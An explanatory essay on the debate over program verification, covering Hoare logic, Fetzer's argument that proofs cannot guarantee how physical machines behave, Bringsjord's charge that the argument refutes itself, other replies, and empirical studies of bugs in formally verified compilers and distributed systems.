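# Selmer Bringsjord's "A Vindication of Program Verification" and James Fetzer's case against verifying programs

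## Program verification and Fetzer's case against it

Program verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets its specification, rather than testing it on sample inputs. In 1988 James Fetzer, a philosopher of science at the University of Minnesota, Duluth, argued that no such proof can guarantee how a program will behave when a physical machine runs it. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, replied in "A Vindication of Program Verification" (*History and Philosophy of Logic*, 2015) that Fetzer's argument is self-refuting. They disagree about what kind of knowledge a proof can give about a machine.

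Fetzer came to the question from logic. Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on software for constructing proofs, recalls that Fetzer won a prize at Princeton for the best senior thesis of 1962. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) adds that many people now know Fetzer for his later conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks and the Sandy Hook school shooting. Those theories have no bearing on his 1988 argument.

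### What a verifier proves

Chajed's *Lecture 1*, the opening notes of a university course, lists three ingredients of verification: the code, a specification, and a proof that the code follows the specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the program should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that filters out call centres. Its specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every few days, check each incoming number against it, and block the call if the number is listed.

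A proof covers every input, which testing can do only for very small programs. A single 64-bit variable can take about 1.8 × 10^19 values, and a machine testing a billion per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

The standard way of writing such proofs goes back to C. A. R. Hoare, then at the Queen's University of Belfast. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, then the assertion R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition. Take the instruction x := x + 1, which adds one to the variable x and puts the result back in x, and suppose that x starts out with some value n. The verifier wants to prove:

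x = n {x := x + 1} x = n + 1

According to Hoare's axiom of assignment, whatever is to be true of x after the assignment x := f must be true of f before it. To verify x := x + 1, the verifier takes the condition wanted afterwards, x = n + 1, and replaces x with x + 1. The result, x + 1 = n + 1, must hold before the assignment. By ordinary arithmetic it holds whenever x = n, so the rule of consequence lets the verifier use x = n as the precondition instead.

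If the condition after one instruction is the same as the condition before the next, Hoare's rule of composition lets us combine the two proofs into one proof about both instructions run in sequence. For example, x := x + 1 takes x from n to n + 1, and running it again takes x from n + 1 to n + 2, so the two instructions together take x from n to n + 2.

Verifying a loop also requires an assertion that stays true through every pass. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The assertion is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, because x = x + y × 0, and each pass preserves it, because r falls by y and y × q rises by y. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, so r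 and q must then be the right remainder and quotient, whatever x and y were. Hoare's formal version of this proof takes twelve lines. He notes that it describes the result only if the program finishes. This program never finishes when y = 0, because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged.

### An overflow and a faulty bit

Suppose x := x + 1 runs on an actual eight-bit register, a small store inside a processor that can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. When the register holds 255, all eight bits are 1. Adding 1 changes them all to 0, and the final carry is lost because there is no ninth bit to hold it. The register then holds 0, although the proof led the verifier to expect 256.

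The error is in the mathematical model, not the machine. The verifier took "+" to mean addition on the unlimited whole numbers, but this chip adds modulo 256. Hoare addressed this problem in 1969. His nine basic axioms of arithmetic are true of both the infinite integers and the finite, non-negative ones that computers handle, so a verifier needs an extra axiom for what happens beyond the largest number, max. Hoare offers three. In the first, the operation has no result and the program never completes. In the second, max + 1 = max, so the register would stay at 255. In the third, max + 1 = 0. A verifier who adopts the third can deduce the 0 in advance, and one who wants x = n + 1 in the everyday sense can add n < 255 to the precondition. Either repair needs only pen and paper, though Hoare notes that the deduced properties need not hold unless the machine satisfies the chosen axiom.

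Suppose instead that the lowest bit of the register is stuck at 0. If x starts at 4 (00000100 in binary), the answer should be 5 (00000101), but the stuck bit leaves 4 in the register. The model of arithmetic is right for this design of chip, but this particular chip does not conform to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "malfunction" for a machine that does not act as its program requires, and calls a program that does not meet its specification flawed. The chip has to be replaced, and rereading the proof would not have revealed the fault.

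### Hoare's ambition

Hoare opened the 1969 paper by calling computer programming "an exact science". He wrote that one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of executing a program in any given environment from its text alone. He later described writing programs as "a mathematical activity like the solution of differential equations", a line quoted at the top of the University at Buffalo's reading list on the debate, *Can Programs Be Verified?* Yet the 1969 paper also allows for hardware faults such as a stuck bit. Once people have proved the program, the hardware and the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) correct, they can predict results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Hoare treated this limit as a minor qualification, but Fetzer thought it changed the kind of knowledge that program verification could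 yield.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had earlier attacked program verification on social grounds in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and that nobody will do this for the long, unreadable proofs that verifiers produce. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, still found their account of how the two sorts of proof differ "pretty accurate". Fetzer largely set the social argument aside, and his own objection would stand even if every mathematician had checked a program's proof and found no errors.

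### The argument of 1988

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, accuses the verifiers of an equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. The word is "program", which they apply both to an abstract structure and to the thing that makes a machine act. As a reconstruction in numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. An algorithm is an abstract logical structure, and deduction alone can establish its properties.
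2. A program is a causal model of such a structure: a physical realisation of an algorithm, suited to being run on a machine.
3. Deduction without empirical premises establishes nothing certain about how a causal system will behave.
4. Therefore no proof by deduction alone can conclusively verify how a program will perform.

The first premise concedes a good deal. Everything that Hoare proved about division by repeated subtraction remains proved, as a theorem about the algorithm.

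The second is partly a choice of words. Many people use "program" for a text, and philosophers have variously taken software to be abstract, physical, or both. But someone who insists on the textual sense can put "running program" into the argument without weakening it, because the people who depend on a program depend on what the machine does.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Paulson, who rejects Fetzer's conclusion, explains the premise by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. We can know that a theorem follows from its axioms, and always will, without observing anything. Beliefs about physical objects rest on observation, so they face the problem of induction, because however often something has happened, no proof shows that it will happen next time. For example, a register that has added correctly a trillion times may fail on the next addition.

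Fetzer applies this to the smallest step a program can make. On paper, x := x + 1 involves substituting one expression for another, and Hoare remarks that one can easily check from the form of a text alone whether it is an instance of the assignment axiom. In a computer, the same assignment changes the electrical state of some memory cells. Applied to those cells, the axiom is a generalisation about electronics, and the stuck bit is a counterexample. Doubt about one step then extends to later steps, since the rule of composition makes the outcome of each step the starting point of the next.

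This is why Fetzer distinguishes absolute from relative verification. Absolute verification is proof from logical axioms alone, with no empirical premises. Relative verification also uses empirical premises, for example that the hardware works as its makers describe. The division algorithm allows an absolute verification. A machine that runs it allows only a relative one, which shows that the machine will end up with the right quotient if the registers store what they should. Even perfect reasoning can't make the conclusion more certain than the empirical premises. Proving the hardware correct as well, as Hoare suggests, would not remove these premises. Such a proof starts from axioms that describe the circuits, and people still have to check by observation whether a given piece of silicon fits the description.

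Fetzer found a clear case of relative verification among the verifiers. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), a message to an internet discussion group, he quoted J Strother Moore, a leading figure in the field, on what one can claim for a verified system: "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Moore had called this a startling claim, and Fetzer remarked drily that it should be welcome news to sports car manufacturers and cruise missile commanders. Another verifier, William Bevier, based his approach on formally defined abstract machines, and Fetzer objected that someone still has to establish that such models are adequate to the physical world.

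Fetzer's 1988 paper concludes that the success of verification as a "generally applicable and completely reliable" method for guaranteeing performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". This is narrower than the slogan that nobody can verify programs. Fetzer would not have accepted the claim without the words "completely reliable", since he grants that proofs provide evidence. "Generally applicable" allows exceptions, such as a program for a purely abstract machine, which has no physical behaviour to guarantee. The word "theoretical" makes the claim stronger than the usual complaints about cost and effort, because faster software and more patient programmers would not make such a method possible.

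Fetzer's claim is also different from a famous result in logic, though the two are easily confused. The result is that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. In *Reasons why you don't prove your programs are correct* (1990), a discussion that Steve Stevenson of Clemson University had opened, Geoff Barrett explained that this does not rule out a correct proof for a particular program. It also does not rule out a proof checker, a program that tests mechanically whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules. Fetzer's objection applies even after a checker has approved the proof.

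### Fetzer's later restatements

The paper drew angry letters from computer scientists in 1989, and the quarrel continued over the internet the following winter. Fetzer's main opponent there was Charlie Martin of Duke University, who routinely proved his own programs correct by hand. Martin used the name "Fetzer's Dilemma" for the question of how mathematics, which is deductive, can apply to a world about which people can only gather data and test hypotheses. He accepted the distinction but complained that it was already well known. On 25 February 1990 Fetzer protested that he had attacked Hoare's position, not the whole field, and that he had always allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Martin answered the next day that he still read the 1988 paper as a condemnation of all program verification. To show that verifiers had long known the point, he quoted one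 of them, Donald Good, who wrote in 1985 that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

That same day Fetzer tried to calm the dispute. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he separated eight theses and judged each one.

| Thesis | Fetzer's verdict |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs of correctness can give an absolute, conclusive guarantee of performance | False |
| They can give only relative, inconclusive evidence about performance | True |
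| They should be the only method for assessing the reliability of software | False |
| They should be the principal method | False |
| They should be one method among several | True |
| Verifying a program always requires a formal proof | False |
| It always requires at least a sketch of a proof | Open to debate |
| It always requires deductive reasoning | True |

Fetzer wrote that his 1988 paper was about the first two. He added that people can accept the risk of running a video game that has been assessed only by proof, but not a radiation therapy machine. "We cannot know without testing the system," he wrote. Martin answered that he could disagree with effectively none of this.

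Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois objected that nothing gives an absolute guarantee of performance, certainly not testing, so it is misleading to single out proof as inconclusive. This is a good objection to anyone who would replace proof with testing. It is weaker against Fetzer, who wanted both, and who wanted tests because they examine the physical machine.

It is unclear whether anyone actually held the first thesis. The opening sentence of Hoare's 1969 paper supports it, but the paper's remark about the electronics counts against it. Martin reported that Hoare had written elsewhere that a program needs no tests once it has been proved correct, a view Martin called folly. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. If Martin read Hoare correctly, at least one eminent computer scientist held that position, but many readers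 thought the 1988 paper had a much broader target.

In *Philosophical Aspects of Program Verification*, a reply to his critics, Fetzer (1991) framed the debate more generally, as one about what hardware and software are and what kinds of knowledge people can acquire about their performance. He had already told Martin that the questions were "problems in the theory of knowledge" rather than technical points about verification. Framed this way, the debate depends almost entirely on the third premise, about what deduction can establish, and little on the double meaning of "program".

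## Bringsjord's argument that Fetzer refutes himself

Charlie Martin and others had answered Fetzer by explaining what verifiers really claim for their proofs. Bringsjord instead examined Fetzer's reasoning. His paper appeared in a special issue on logic in the history and philosophy of computer science. In their introduction to the issue, *When Logic Meets Engineering*, De Mol and Primiero (2015) write that he reopens the debate "at a different level", because he attacks the logical consistency of Fetzer's argument.

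In his abstract, Bringsjord credits Fetzer with the "seminal insight" that program verification, however "Platonic" it may seem, has to deal with "messy, real-world causation", which is never wholly reliable. So he and Fetzer agree about the chip with the stuck bit. This concession is so large that, although the paper's title suggests nearly the opposite, De Mol and Primiero cite it in a footnote for "the practical impossibility of program correctness".

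Fetzer holds that program verification is not even a theoretical possibility. Bringsjord calls this position and Fetzer's argument for it a "position-argument pair", and says the pair is "demonstrably self-refuting". He explains the charge by comparing Fetzer with two imaginary people.

### "My sole claim" and modus tollens

One of these people says, in an English sentence that starts with "My sole claim", that every claim in an English sentence starting with those words is false. Call this sentence S. If S were true, every such sentence would be false, including S itself, so S cannot be true. It can be false without contradiction, as long as some other such sentence, like "My sole claim is that snow is white", is true. This makes S different from "This sentence is false", which is false if true and true if false. We can find out that S is false by logic alone, without asking why anyone believes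 it.

According to Bringsjord, Fetzer uses modus tollens to argue that modus tollens is invalid. Modus tollens is the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". For example, suppose that if a register added 1 to 4 correctly, it holds 5, and that it does not hold 5. Then it did not add correctly. The rule is valid because true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. If the register had added correctly, it would hold 5, which contradicts the premise that it doesn't.

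A sceptic about modus tollens might argue that if the rule were valid, it would never lead from truths to a falsehood, that in some puzzling case it did, and that it is therefore not valid. This argument is itself an instance of modus tollens. If the rule is invalid, the sceptic's last step is unjustified, and if the rule is valid, the sceptic's conclusion is false, so the sceptic has not proved anything in either case.

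Philosophers use "self-refuting" for several different faults. In *Self-Refuting Statements*, Frame separates plain contradictions ("Socrates is mortal and Socrates is not mortal") from statements to which their own criticism applies, such as "All statements are false". The sentence S is of the second kind. Frame also lists statements that fail because of who utters them, such as "I am lying now". Bartlett's article on self-destructing philosophical positions, *Hoisted by Their Own Petards* (1988), uses the term "pragmatical self-referential inconsistency", which fits a conflict between what people assert and what they do in asserting it.

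The modus tollens sceptic has a fault of this practical sort, and so would Fetzer if Bringsjord is right. Richard Lipton, one of the three computer scientists who attacked verification on social grounds in 1979, described the fault in *Self-Defeating Sentences* (2011), where he wrote of arguments that "succeed in revealing why they cannot succeed".

Bringsjord introduces the modus tollens sceptic with the words "more accurately", and the sceptic is indeed the better match for Fetzer. Fetzer's position is about programs but is not itself a program, so it does not refute itself as S does. Any self-refutation must come from how he argues for it.

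### The argument in numbered premises

The premises below are reconstructed from Bringsjord's abstract and from De Mol and Primiero's summary. According to that summary, Bringsjord finds in Fetzer's position "the very same fallibility" that Fetzer attributes to computing.

1. Fetzer offers a deductive argument and asks readers to accept its conclusion on the strength of it.
2. People produce and check deductive arguments by means of brains and paper, which are physical systems.
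3. Physical systems are fallible, and no deduction can rule out that one of them will go wrong.
4. If people can reach a conclusion only through a fallible physical process, no deduction establishes it conclusively.
5. Therefore Fetzer's argument does not conclusively establish its own conclusion.

There is little to say against the first premise. Fetzer's conclusion concerns what is possible in theory, which nobody could settle by counting crashes.

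The second is also hard to deny. Hoare's proof about division takes twelve lines, and anyone who checks the ninth has to remember or reread the earlier ones, so a lapse of memory or eyesight can cause a mistake. A believer in immaterial minds might object that reasoning is not a physical process, but people who believe this also make mistakes in long division.

Fetzer cannot reject the third premise, because his own case against the verifiers depends on it.

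The argument is most open to attack at its fourth premise. Fetzer restricted only what deduction can establish about physical things, but the fourth premise also restricts the conclusions that physical things reach about any subject. For example, people use their brains to work out that 17 divided by 5 gives 3 with remainder 2, but this is a fact about numbers, so only the wider restriction applies to it. Bringsjord needs that wider restriction, and it isn't obvious that Fetzer ever accepted it.

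### Can Fetzer separate arguments from acts of reasoning?

Fetzer can defend himself with the distinction his whole case depends on, between abstract structures and their physical realisations. An argument is distinct from the events in the brain of someone thinking it through, just as an algorithm is distinct from the program that realises it. A misfiring neuron doesn't affect whether the argument's premises entail its conclusion.

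Other writers find this kind of separation indispensable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that adding an item to the head of a list and then removing the head returns the original list. This follows from the axioms for lists, and programmers rely on it without thinking about any particular memory chip. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle draws a similar distinction but reverses Fetzer's terms, using "program" for a purely mathematical object and "code" for what creates signals in a computing device.

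Bringsjord's best answer is that Fetzer needs more than a valid argument. Fetzer wants his readers to *know* that no proof can guarantee a program's performance, and to know this from his argument they have to check it. Ladkin, summarising a paper by one of his correspondents, distinguishes between an objective property of a program, people's knowledge of that property, and their confidence in that knowledge. We can treat arguments the same way. The validity of Fetzer's argument does not depend on anyone's brain, but knowing that it is valid does. If Fetzer may ignore brains when he judges his own argument, a verifier may surely ignore chips when judging a proof.

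Fetzer could accept that last point. He already allows absolute verification of algorithms, in which the verifier ignores the chips, but he denies that the result carries over to a machine. If a tired reader slips while checking a sound proof about the division algorithm, the theorem is still true. But even when the reader checks the proof perfectly, a stuck bit in the chip can make the machine give the wrong quotient. A prediction about the machine can therefore fail through a fault in the proof or in the chip. Fetzer's conclusion doesn't predict what any particular machine will do, so it can fail only through a fault in his reasoning or premises.

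Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a checker misses a fatal error in 1 proof out of 1,000, and 1 chip in 1,000 departs from its description. If the two risks are independent, we can rely on the theorem about the algorithm in 999 cases out of 1,000 and on the prediction about the machine in about 998. If only one chip in a billion is faulty, the two figures are practically equal.

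This gives Bringsjord a further reply. Suppose someone writes Fetzer's argument in a formal language and runs a proof checker on it. If we can trust the checker's verdict, we can trust a program to perform correctly on a physical machine. If we can't, it is hard to see why we should trust a human reader, who is probably less careful, since Fetzer's appeal to causation gives no reason to trust brains over computers.

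That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human reasoning avoids the problem. But Fetzer's point is about the kind of premise a conclusion needs. A prediction about a chip needs the premise that the chip works as described, however small the risk that this premise is false. Fetzer's own conclusion does not need the premise that his brain works as described. A person needs a healthy brain to follow his argument, but the argument does not include the premise that the person's brain is healthy.

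Bringsjord's argument fits somewhat awkwardly with his own views. In the editor's note to the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2018), Piotr Boltuc reports that Bringsjord treats computer science as a proper part of mathematical logic. The publication list of the RAIR Lab (2022), Bringsjord's research group, includes his 2019 article "Computer Science as Immaterial Formal Logic". Someone who thinks computer science is immaterial can hardly insist that arguments are only events in brains. But Bringsjord needs only Fetzer's beliefs to show that Fetzer refutes himself, and he can emphasize the physical side of reasoning because Fetzer emphasized the physical side of computing.

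### Can Fetzer hold his conclusion as fallible?

Fetzer could also give up any claim to certainty. He could say that his argument is well supported, that it may contain a mistake, and that it is reasonable to believe the conclusion in the meantime.

He would lose little by this, because doubting a guarantee takes less evidence than giving one. A maker who promises that a bridge will never fail needs extraordinary evidence, but an inspector can reasonably doubt the promise after finding a girder that looks cracked, even without being certain that it is. Similarly, someone who has seen a stuck bit spoil the result of a proved program has good reason to doubt that proofs are completely reliable guarantees of performance.

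Even the modus tollens sceptic can avoid self-refutation in a similar way. A sceptic who thinks the rule has rare exceptions can still use it in ordinary cases and treat the results as probable. The sceptic's argument defeats itself only if an invalid rule gives no support at all. Likewise, Fetzer refutes himself only if he thinks a fallible argument is worthless, and he never said so.

Bringsjord can answer that Fetzer must then hold verifiers to the same standard as himself. If a fallible argument entitles Fetzer to declare something impossible, a fallible proof entitles a verifier to declare a program correct. This is fair, but Fetzer had in effect agreed to it in February 1990, when he accepted that proofs of correctness give relative, inconclusive evidence about performance. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether such evidence should be called "verification".

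Bringsjord might add that "not even a theoretical possibility" is a strange phrase for Fetzer to use if he thinks his conclusion is only well supported. This is less convincing, because someone can claim that a thing is impossible without being certain of the claim. A student who has read the proof once may be only fairly sure that no fraction squared gives exactly 2, but the student is still claiming that such a fraction is impossible.

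### The missing qualifiers

In the abstract, Bringsjord reports Fetzer as claiming that program verification "is not even a theoretical possibility". This overstates Fetzer's claim by omitting his qualifiers, "generally applicable" and "completely reliable". De Mol and Primiero, in the same special issue, understate it. They attribute to Fetzer the "practical impossibility" of excluding malfunctions, although he meant more than a practical difficulty.

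The charge of self-refutation is much easier to bring against the unqualified claim that proofs verify nothing because fallible physical things are involved. If Fetzer thought this, his own argument would establish nothing either, since it also involves such things. But if he thought only that proofs are not *completely reliable* guarantees of what machines do, his argument could be less than completely reliable and still be a good one. Bringsjord would then also have to show that Fetzer presented his argument as completely reliable.

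This extra premise is somewhat plausible. Fetzer drew a conclusion about theoretical possibility, and he held that deduction alone can settle questions about abstract structures. He may well have thought that his own argument settled the matter by deduction too. But a valid deduction makes its conclusion only as certain as its premises. One of Fetzer's premises, that a program is a causal model of an algorithm, is a philosophical thesis that others dispute, and his argument doesn't require anyone to regard it as beyond doubt.

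Restoring the qualifiers therefore weakens Bringsjord's case more than any other defence Fetzer could offer. The argument still has force against readers who took the 1988 paper to condemn all program verification, as Martin did, and who agreed with it.

### From a failed argument to a vindication

If all these objections fail and Fetzer does refute himself, then his argument gives us no reason to believe that program verification is impossible. That wouldn't show that it is possible, because someone can argue badly for a true conclusion. Similarly, the modus tollens sceptic's blunder is no evidence that modus tollens is valid. We know that it is valid because we can check, as with the register, that it never leads from truths to a falsehood.

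The word "vindication" in Bringsjord's title suggests the stronger result. He would have established it if Fetzer's position resembled the "My sole claim" sentence, because logic alone would then show the position to be false. But the comparison that Bringsjord calls more accurate supports only the weaker result. Ladkin argues more directly, by constructing a trivial case in which a proof does show that a real program meets its specification, and this kind of argument doesn't depend on Fetzer's mistakes.

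Bringsjord could get a little further with an argument from ordinary mathematics:

1. If fallible checking makes program verification impossible, it makes ordinary mathematical proof impossible too.
2. Ordinary mathematical proof is possible.
3. Therefore fallible checking does not make program verification impossible.

This argument is an instance of modus tollens. It removes one obstacle to verification, though others may remain. A sceptic who is sure that fallible checking makes verification impossible can reverse the argument by accepting the first premise and concluding that ordinary proof is impossible too, at least if proof means certainty. The essayist Gwern discusses such reversals under the maxim "One man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens", where modus ponens is the rule that infers "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P".

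Some people do think of mathematics in roughly this way. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, treats people, programs and communities as kinds of proof verifier, each with its limitations. He quotes the view that checking a proof, whether by person or machine, is only probabilistically valid.

Both directions of the argument are valid, so the choice between them depends on which of the two claims we find harder to give up. Most people would rather keep saying that Euclid proved there are infinitely many primes than stop because neurons sometimes misfire, so Bringsjord's direction is the more comfortable one. Run that way, the argument gives a verifier who has carefully checked a proof about an algorithm as much right to call the result proved as a mathematician has with any other theorem.

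Parity doesn't extend to the running program without further evidence, and no mistake of Fetzer's could tell us whether a machine's registers work.

De Mol and Primiero report Bringsjord's argument without judging whether it succeeds. They take it to reinforce the "dual nature" of computer science as a field of both logic and physical machinery. Searches by title and topic turned up no published reply to Bringsjord's paper, from Fetzer or anyone else. Verifiers may have had little interest in the dispute. Edgar Daylight, a historian of computing with a paper in the same special issue, blogged as egdaylight that he was "100% convinced" that the vast majority of program verification researchers had not taken Fetzer's objections seriously. Daylight added that they might have very good reasons, and wanted to know what they were.

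## What a proof can establish about a running program

Verifiers and their sympathisers had published reasons for resisting Fetzer, most of them within a year of his paper. Their replies, unlike Bringsjord's, concern what verifiers promise or what a proof describes. These writers dispute less of Fetzer's argument than Bringsjord does, but we learn much more from them about what a proof is good for.

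### Five other replies

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists accused him of attacking a "straw man". They wrote that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee of what a program does on hardware, and that Fetzer had cited nobody who claimed it did. This effectively concedes his point about physical machines and disputes only whether the point needed making. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare's account, so the charge held only if Hoare's position was a straw man. He classed the proofs they mentioned about compilers, operating systems and hardware as relative verification.

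The ten may have been too sure that nobody had promised so much. That September, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who had worked on verification since the early 1960s, wrote a draft on the controversy, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. McCarthy (1989) says the goal of the field is "to eliminate testing the program on cases", but he also lists ways a verified program can still go wrong, starting with machine failure.

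The logician Jon Barwise thought both sides were confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) argued that a proof of correctness is a theorem about a model of a computer, and that it applies to the real computer as far as the model fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and Barwise thought that models of computers fit better than most. He accepted Fetzer's theoretical limit and rejected only the pessimistic conclusion that verification has little to offer. His defence is weaker for systems such as air traffic control, where the model must also cover the users and their surroundings, and he said that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

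Richard Dudley, an MIT mathematician who read Barwise's column, then found some evidence for the ten. In February 1990 he pointed out that Fetzer had stopped quoting Hoare too soon. After comparing programming with solving differential equations, Hoare had added that "all the actual evidence is against" such principles, and that neither computers nor programs are as he had described them.

Ladkin uses a counterexample to refute the claim that no proof can ever show that a running program meets a specification. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and some specifications are logically true, such as "x ends up as n + 1 or it does not". A one-step proof that assumes nothing about the hardware shows that every real program meets this specification on every real machine. But the proof works only because the specification rules nothing out, so even a register with a stuck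 bit meets it. One can accept this counterexample and still agree with Fetzer that no "generally applicable" method exists.

Hähnle reserves "program" for a mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device. He accuses Fetzer of starting from the true premise that nobody can formally verify code and fallaciously concluding that nobody can verify programs. Hähnle agrees with Fetzer about machines, since he calls code "contingent". The accusation is largely verbal, because Hähnle's "program" is close to Fetzer's "algorithm", and Fetzer allowed absolute verification of algorithms. Hähnle's empirical claim is more useful. He thinks the gap between program and code is small in practice, because the tools that translate programs into code introduce very few errors, and memory and communication have their own error correction.

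Paulson compares verification with physics, noting that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has dramatic effects in the real world. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that theorems can't guide expectations about physical things. But physicists trust the equation because experiments agree with it, and Fetzer said that a proof lacks that kind of evidence. Paulson accepts that such evidence is needed. He reports that the developers of seL4, an operating system core with a proof covering all its functions, still test its speed, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether its interface is what people intended.

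Testing can't replace proof. Paulson imagines a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Symons and Horner (2019) calculate in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that even a 1,000-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines has about 10^30 possible paths.

### Four conditions on a real run

Except in Ladkin's trivial case, then, a proof establishes what a machine will do only if certain other conditions hold. McCarthy's list of what can still go wrong reduces to four such conditions.

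1. **The specification is the right one.** McCarthy imagines a program that tells aircraft when to land. One specification relates its inputs to its outputs, and a verifier can settle from the program's text and the rules of the language whether the program meets it. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. This also depends on the sensors, the radio, the obedience of the pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system.

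2. **The model of the language and the machine is faithful.** The overflow in the eight-bit register was a failure of this kind. Hähnle notes that most verification tools nevertheless let their users reason with unlimited whole numbers. This is incorrect in general, but harmless for a procedure that only ever handles small ones. The model also includes assumptions about the compiler, the operating system and the network.

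3. **The proof checker is sound**, meaning that it accepts only proofs whose steps follow the rules. A sceptic can ask who verifies the checker, and then who verifies that verification. McCarthy answered that a checker is a single program, so it can deserve a great deal of human scrutiny, and that it can also check proofs about itself. He admitted that this isn't conclusive.

4. **The hardware works.** The register with the stuck bit fails here.

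If all four hold, the run will meet the specification. The proof establishes none of them, and some are more doubtful than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the specification is wrong in 1 project out of 100, the model in 1 out of 1,000, the checker in 1 out of 100,000 and the hardware in 1 out of a billion. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most the sum of these, about 1.1 per cent. The specification accounts for roughly nine-tenths of that sum, and perfect hardware would hardly change it. McCarthy also thought that machine error caused only a small share of real failures, since he wrote that we would be much better off if programs usually failed because of it.

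### Errors in verified software

Two groups of researchers have looked for errors in software that came with proofs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct meaning under the C standard and end by printing a number that summarises their results. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran all the versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code for others without warning.

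One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that much of its translation preserves the meaning of programs. The proof did not cover the front end, the part that first processes the source text, and six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were there. One of them affected the comparison −1 <= (1 && x), which should give 1 because the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. CompCert produced code that returned 0 because it did not treat the comparison as signed.

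Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers down to −32,768, and CompCert generated code that put −44,432 in it. The model set no limit on the field, so the proof could not rule this out. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the mistake. The proof had gone wrong in the same way as a proof about x := x + 1 that ignores the size of the register.

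Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every compiler they tested except CompCert. This part rewrites programs to make them faster. By early 2011 CompCert's developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of their reports. Yang's team spent about six years of processor time testing this newer version and found no case where it produced wrong code. These tests can't prove that no such case exists, especially as Csmith did not generate programs with recursion, strings or fractional numbers. But the other compilers had failed much easier tests, and the commercial ones had each failed within a few hours.

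In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is a distributed system, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay in agreement when messages get lost or a machine crashes. The researchers read the code and tested it with a tool that disrupted the network and the file system. They found 16 bugs in three places.

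| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer connecting verified code to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's whole request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when it did not |
| The specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client repeated a condition already known to be true, so it could never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool that ran IronFleet's verifier missed the message that the prover had crashed, and passed any program, even one asserting a falsehood |

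None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement, although the team searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. The study also covered only three prototypes, which is a small sample.

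A bug in Verdi shows that verified code can fail when it runs. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind queried another server for the missing entries. The function that collected them came from verified code, but it ran out of memory because it called itself once for each entry it passed over. The proof covered which entries the function returns but not how much memory it uses.

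Both studies support Fetzer's case, because the proofs in each depended on empirical premises, some of which turned out to be false. They also support verification, since the proofs seem to have removed the errors they were about. Fonseca and colleagues explain why this is likely. One programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary software, but a verified property fails in a verified component only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide the first. Neither study provides much evidence about faulty chips, because Fonseca and colleagues excluded hardware and Yang and colleagues were looking for compiler errors.

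### Proofs written by AI

For decades the main obstacle to verification was the effort it took. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post, reports that the makers of seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. The blogger wrote part of a program for unpacking compressed files and asked several language models to prove four general properties of a table the code builds, such as that every entry leads to a valid next entry. The models took about 20 minutes, though they had to change some of the code to make it easier to reason about. The blogger wasn't sure that this would work as well for large systems.

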